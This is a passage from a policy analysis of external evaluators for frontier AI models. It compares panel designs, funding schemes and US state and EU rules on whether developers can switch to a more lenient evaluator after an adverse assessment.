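| One evaluator, no change | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Up to three, one pass is enough | 54 | 1 | 37 | 40 | 1,430 |
| Appeal to two new evaluators | 22 | 15 | 21 | 48 | 1,350 |
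| Majority of three | 6 | 22 | 13 | 51 | 2,180 |
| All three must pass | 0.2 | 217 | 10 | 148 | 2,390 |

Shared errors weaken the case for unanimity in particular. If evaluators always shared a verdict, a panel would be no more accurate than one evaluator. If they share a verdict half the time, requiring unanimity instead of a majority stops about three more unsafe models and refuses 97 more safe ones. That might still be worthwhile for a catastrophic risk, but making the evaluators less alike could do more for the same effort.

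It is hard to know how independent real evaluators are. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards, funders and career paths among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. One METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses much of the concern about AI and human extinction. A shared funder does not prove that two organisations will make the same technical mistake, but people who trained together and talk often may well overlook the same possibilities.

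Reliance on the same information is probably a more direct source of shared errors. Three evaluators that each have four days of black-box access will all miss any problem that takes longer to find or requires access to the model's internals. If all three rely on test results the developer supplied, as METR partly did for GPT-5.6 Sol, a flaw in those results affects every verdict. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors partly because it allows a variety of methods and avoids a single point of failure. A good panel would therefore combine different methods and kinds of access, and its members would record their findings before seeing each other's.

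Several evaluators also form a panel only if they check the same risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI's November pilot has four assessors, but these organisations mostly examine different risks. SecureBio might be the only one to test for biological weapons, in which case hiring more specialists in deception would not correct its mistake. If a model had to satisfy three evaluators, each checking a different risk and wrongly refusing 10% of safe models, it would face the 27.1% rate of false refusals without the protection of having the same risk checked three times.

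In an open letter they signed in September, AI researchers asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The groups would work as a panel if their assignments overlapped heavily, and would otherwise divide the labour. Paying for the overlap would make sense for the one or two most dangerous abilities.

### When someone else chooses or pays

Both bars would matter much less if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. The developer could no longer go straight to the most lenient evaluator, and evaluators would have less to gain from pleasing the developer. Proposals vary, and paying evaluators from a common fund is a smaller change than taking the choice away from the developer.

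Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each frontier developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would be a practical way to start, but the fund would then have to show that its founders did not influence its choices.

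Anthropic recommends government or pooled funding. To prevent "evaluator shopping", it suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that developers could be randomly assigned highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. It adds that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private ones. But clear reasoning is easier to rate than accuracy, so an evaluator could earn a high rating for careful reports that miss a danger.

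Anthropic currently chooses its evaluators and pays at least one of them. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, citing the urgency, though it says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That much money would help with the shortage of evaluators, but it could also produce lock-in even without a rule against changing evaluators, since neither company would find it easy to end the partnership.

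Siegel-Singh likewise wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, citing the history of bond ratings. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy. They think insurers would be good funders because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they do not recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together made pollution audits far more accurate.

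None of these funds would end evaluators' dependence on developers for access. A developer could still reward lenient evaluators by giving them a better version of the model or more helpful staff. An assigned evaluator would need the same access as one the developer had chosen, and a way to complain if it did not get it.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified candidates. If only two organisations can test a particular biological risk, drawing lots between them does little, and the developer can guess which one might be chosen. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends accreditation and services that broker relationships between evaluators and companies. A broker could offer a shortlist of accredited specialists and let the developer object to one for a stated reason. That would be weaker than random assignment but easier to use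 while specialists are scarce.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer also risks creating another concentrated power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A fund that always chose the same evaluators would keep their errors in place as effectively as a bar on changing evaluators. It should therefore vary its choices and occasionally commission two evaluators to examine the same model, to find out how often they disagree.

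### Cost, delay, secrecy and the supply of evaluators

In the example, a majority panel needs about 2.2 assessments per model, even if the third evaluator works only when the first two disagree. At Brundage and colleagues' rough price for a limited audit, that adds about $350,000 to $700,000 per model. Deeper audits would cost several times more, but a frontier developer could afford this for a major release. A second automated test can be far cheaper. For example, ARC Prize's best run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000.

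Time may be scarcer than money. If a full evaluation takes twenty working days, three evaluators working at once need about four weeks. Appealing a refusal to two more evaluators would bring the total to about eight. But an appeal delays only developers whose models fail, while a panel occupies three teams for every model. A panel therefore makes more sense for a new and unusually capable model, and an appeal for a routine update. A strict bar on changing evaluators can also cause delay if the developer's only permitted evaluator is busy with another developer's launch.

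Every additional evaluator is another organisation that could leak secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* argues that both sides need protection, because developers want to keep their models private and evaluators want to keep their tests private. It finds that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. A panel of three evaluators might have to expose three sets of private questions to the same developer, which could then train on them.

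Developers worry more about leaks to rivals. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion include having company staff observe embedded evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce the risk of a leak but would quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators. Three developers with three evaluators each would need nine separate organisations, and the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, including an advocacy group, the Center for Democracy and Technology.

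It would also conflict with existing plans, since Anthropic expects Accenture to work for other developers. Applying the restriction to individual staff instead of whole organisations would let larger evaluators serve several companies with separate teams. Small specialists would struggle to staff separate teams, and they are often the only ones who can test for a particular danger.

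## What AI laws, codes and contracts say about changing evaluator

No US state law on frontier AI stops a developer that dislikes an assessment from hiring another evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also allows this, and published accounts of developers' contracts with evaluators mention no limit on it. The laws, code and contracts differ mainly in how much the developer must reveal about the first assessment, and to whom. The relevant questions for each are who chooses and pays the evaluator, whether the developer must disclose earlier results, whether anything restricts a change of evaluator, and what follows an adverse finding.

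### California's verifiers and auditors

California adopted two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", assessors that the agency designates as expert in judging AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to use one. A developer that wants an assessment chooses the organization and may pay it market rates, but the organization cannot agree to payment that depends on the result.

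SB 813 has no rule on changing verifiers and does not require disclosure of an earlier assessment. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on matters such as its methods, governance and funding, so the agency will not learn from these reports that a verifier failed a model and the developer went to another. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing verifiers whose integrity or competence is in doubt. It could eventually use these procedures to remove a lenient verifier, but the annual reports would give it little help in finding one.

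The law also does not define what counts as a pass. The June version of the bill would have had a new commission write standards for AI systems, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is qualified. Two designated verifiers could therefore use quite different tests, and a developer could choose the one with the easier test.

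A favourable audit may have some value in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case. This rule gives developers much weaker protection than the liability protection that Scholl criticised. It might discourage them from commissioning strict audits, because an injured person's lawyers could try to use an adverse audit against them.

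The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor cannot have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, or assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating for one as soon as they finish a favourable audit.

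The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe each deficiency and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, but a new auditor has no right to see them, and the company does not have to mention that they exist.

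The registry may also miss much of the testing that matters most for frontier models. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a company follows its published safety framework would probably qualify, but testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might not, because that measures the model's capabilities rather than the company's controls.

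An earlier law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers these tests indirectly. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could argue that the summary does not have to include an assessment it commissioned for another purpose.

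An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Legislators removed this requirement, as they did similar provisions in other AI bills. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and how. The two 2026 laws begin to provide such a system, which could make a future audit requirement easier to pass.

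### What California may add

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September sought advice on additional requirements for frontier developers to have a designated verifier on site and to have their safety filings independently verified, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. The order also brought forward work on the two new laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 2027.

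The governor released the expert group's recommendations on 18 November. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. A verifier that was lenient to please a client would then risk losing its licence, provided that the state could detect the leniency.

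CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the group's further recommendation that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Such assignment would do more to prevent shopping than anything in the enacted laws, because the developer would not choose its first evaluator or any replacement.

Developers would apparently still pay auditors, since the group suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees, with the money going to a public computing service. California could therefore remove the developer's choice of auditor without changing who pays, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed both. Assigning auditors might still ease the "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories that Rif Saurous of METR described to a California Senate hearing in October.

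Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Unless they pass one, the developer's freedom to choose remains.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois goes further than California by requiring an outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique among the three states with frontier AI laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House for the bill, SB 315. The Assembly committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

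The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

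The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but a commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic might not. California's AB 1405 is more likely to cover such a partnership, because it also refers to business relationships.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main duties, which include publishing a safety framework, following it, and reporting on new models. An adverse finding therefore means that the developer has materially failed to comply, but not necessarily that a model is dangerous. A developer could adopt an undemanding framework, follow it carefully and receive a favourable audit.

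Illinois has stronger disclosure rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but must generally describe what it removed and why. A new auditor and the public can therefore read the previous auditor's main findings.

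However, the 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report. A developer that expects an unfavourable report could dismiss the auditor before it arrives and hire another. The Act does not require the developer to announce the dismissal, explain it or pass on the unfinished findings. A US listed company, by contrast, must announce the dismissal of its financial auditor. The developer would still need a completed audit, since failing to have one is a violation, but it would have gained time and a second chance. It may also change auditor every year without giving a reason.

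An adverse audit does not by itself stop a release. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, so the publicity may matter more to a developer than the penalty.

But the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so it can make voluntary promises in them enforceable. A developer could write in its framework that it will return a repaired model to the evaluator that failed it, or that it will publish every outside assessment of a released model. If it broke the promise, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The developer could remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. California's SB 53 works in much the same way.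 This is probably the easiest way to create a binding limit on evaluator shopping under existing state law, although it depends on developers volunteering.

New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement like Illinois's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audit the most significant departure from the New York and California laws. Advocates pushed for a similar requirement in both states, but neither final law included one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Developers covered by the RAISE Act can therefore choose whether to use an outside evaluator and can change evaluators freely.

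### Federal proposals

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year and give it access to unredacted documents, staff and records.

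The Center would also receive the verifiers' results. This would fill a gap in the California laws, because a developer could not hide a completed adverse assessment from the government by hiring another verifier. The Center could refer problems to the Attorney General and discipline poor verifiers. The committee's summary includes no limit on changing verifier, so developers could still shop for one, but the Center could compare the results.

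Obernolte also supports the Frontier Act, a bill that would add testing requirements to federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September. No federal requirement was in place by mid-November.

Illinois can also let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own audit requirement, but only if the federal audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois does not restrict changes of auditor, so a federal regime could qualify without restricting them.

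### The EU Code of Practice

The declaration about other notified bodies in EU product-safety law does not cover general-purpose models, so the relevant terms are in the Code of Practice. NPR describes outside evaluation as recommended but not required under EU law. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it makes fairly specific commitments.

A signatory agrees to have qualified independent evaluators assess the serious risks of its most capable models. It can skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already complied, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. One way to search is a 20-business-day public call. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

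The developer chooses the evaluator and must give it adequate access, time and resources. It must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, in which it explains its choice of evaluator and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The explanation concerns the evaluator's qualifications, so a developer could describe why its second evaluator was well qualified without saying why it left the first. The US state laws contain no similar duty to explain the choice.

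The duty to include reports is more useful against evaluator shopping, because a developer that used two evaluators should normally send both reports. But the duty is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so the developer may be able to leave out the first evaluator's report if their contract keeps the findings secret.

After an adverse assessment, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and should proceed only if it is. The AI Office does not have to accept that judgment. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

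The table compares the laws that states have enacted and the EU Code on the five points.

| Instrument | Who chooses | Who pays | Disclosure of earlier results | Limit on changing | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may pay, but not by result | None required | None | Auditor reports to the developer |
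| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer | Not specified | Summaries of assessments under the developer's framework | None | Release still allowed, with possible penalties for breaking the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | Redacted audit report, published within 30 days of receipt | None | Release still allowed, with possible penalties for breaking the framework |
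| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Developer provides resources | Available reports go to the AI Office | None | Developer judges the risk, and the AI Office can intervene |

### Pledges and the evaluators' own standard

The voluntary promises are looser. In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia each pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. A company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep this part of its promise.

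Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to embed evaluators have led to contracts, which deal much more with access than with replacing an evaluator. Embedding could make it harder for a company to switch evaluators quietly, because an evaluator that works alongside the company's staff for months will learn about other assessments. It could also make switching more tempting, because an embedded evaluator is likely to find more problems.

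Anthropic's proposals for legislation would give evaluators more freedom to publish than its current contract terms, which let the company approve reports from evaluators that are new to it. As the Assembly committee quotes the proposals, an evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagreed with the main claims. Apart from having to protect confidential information, it would generally be free to publish what it liked, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. An evaluator that lost its contract after a critical finding could then explain what had happened. The proposed law would require "at least one" independent evaluator but would not require the developer to keep the same one.

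AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, relies on disclosure. According to NPR, it includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how SecureBio's short time with Astra became public. But an evaluator can disclose only what it knows, and a developer may not have told it about an earlier assessment. If evaluators asked every developer about earlier assessments and published the answers, a developer would have to disclose them or lie.

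Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer on that schedule has almost no time to commission another assessment if the first is unfavourable, so it has more reason to hire two evaluators at once and publicise the better result.

### What standard contract terms could do

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

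Standard terms that guarantee every evaluator the same minimum testing time, access and publication rights would stop developers from shopping for a weak contract. At present, one evaluator might insist on twenty days of testing and the right to publish, while another accepts four days and lets the developer approve its report. The developer can pick the second for its weaker terms without knowing how strict its staff are.

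Contracts could also make a change of evaluator visible, using rules from other fields. The developer would have to name every evaluator that had assessed the same model or an earlier version, and let the new evaluator speak to the old one. If the developer ended a contract early, it would have to pay in full and receive the unfinished findings in writing. The old evaluator could disclose publicly that the work had ended and at what stage.

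Suppose a developer dismisses an evaluator on day 15 of a 20-day assessment, after seeing an alarming draft. Under an ordinary private contract, the next evaluator may not know about this. Under the standard terms, the next evaluator would have the draft before starting work, and the public would know that the first assessment had stopped early. The developer could still prefer the second evaluator's opinion, but dismissing the first evaluator would no longer conceal the first opinion.

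Such terms would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator first. They would also have to specify when a modified model counts as the same model.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a strong reason not to sue. The parties could also agree to drop an awkward clause, and a new evaluator looking for its first major client might agree readily.

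An outside body could deal with this by regulating the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could refuse to accredit any evaluator that accepted a client without asking for the previous evaluator's findings. Developers would then find it harder to avoid the handover, because no accredited evaluator could offer to skip it. Ship classification societies already follow a similar rule.

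California may be able to do something similar without a new law. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to consider contractual safeguards when it judges whether a verifier is independent. The agency must publish its criteria by May 2027 and could include a handover clause among those safeguards. But a developer that disliked the clause could still use an evaluator without a state designation, since SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a designated verifier.

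### One adverse result in three places

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer asks evaluator A whether its new model gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon. The developer has promised in its published framework not to release a model that does. Evaluator A concludes that the model does, but the developer thinks A has misread the results. It takes the unchanged model to evaluator B, receives a favourable assessment and releases the model. The laws are as they stood in late 2026, and the developer has signed the EU Code.

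In California, the developer can hire B without telling B or the state about A. When it releases the model, SB 53 requires it to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, so it should include A's adverse finding if A's work was part of that process. If it commissioned A's work as exploratory research, it can argue that the finding does not belong in the summary. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an announcement that mentioned only B. But the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer would say it relied on a qualified evaluator.

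Illinois has similar rules on release and also requires the annual audit. The auditor, C, is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, so it has a good chance of finding A's report. It would then have to decide whether the developer broke its framework by releasing the model based on B's assessment. If C reports a violation, the developer must publish a redacted version of C's report within 30 days, and the Attorney General can sue. The public version might omit much of the reasoning, because details about biological weapons could endanger public safety. The model might have been on sale for most of a year by then. A developer that expected this finding could replace C before the report was finished, although the next auditor would have the same right to see A's work.

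The EU is the most likely of the three to learn about A's assessment around the time of release. The developer must send the AI Office the available reports from outside evaluators and explain its choice of evaluator. If it sends both reports, the AI Office can question the developer about the disagreement, run its own tests and, if A was right, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. If A's contract keeps its findings confidential, the developer might send only B's report. The AI Office could still demand A's, but it would first have to find out that A had assessed the model.
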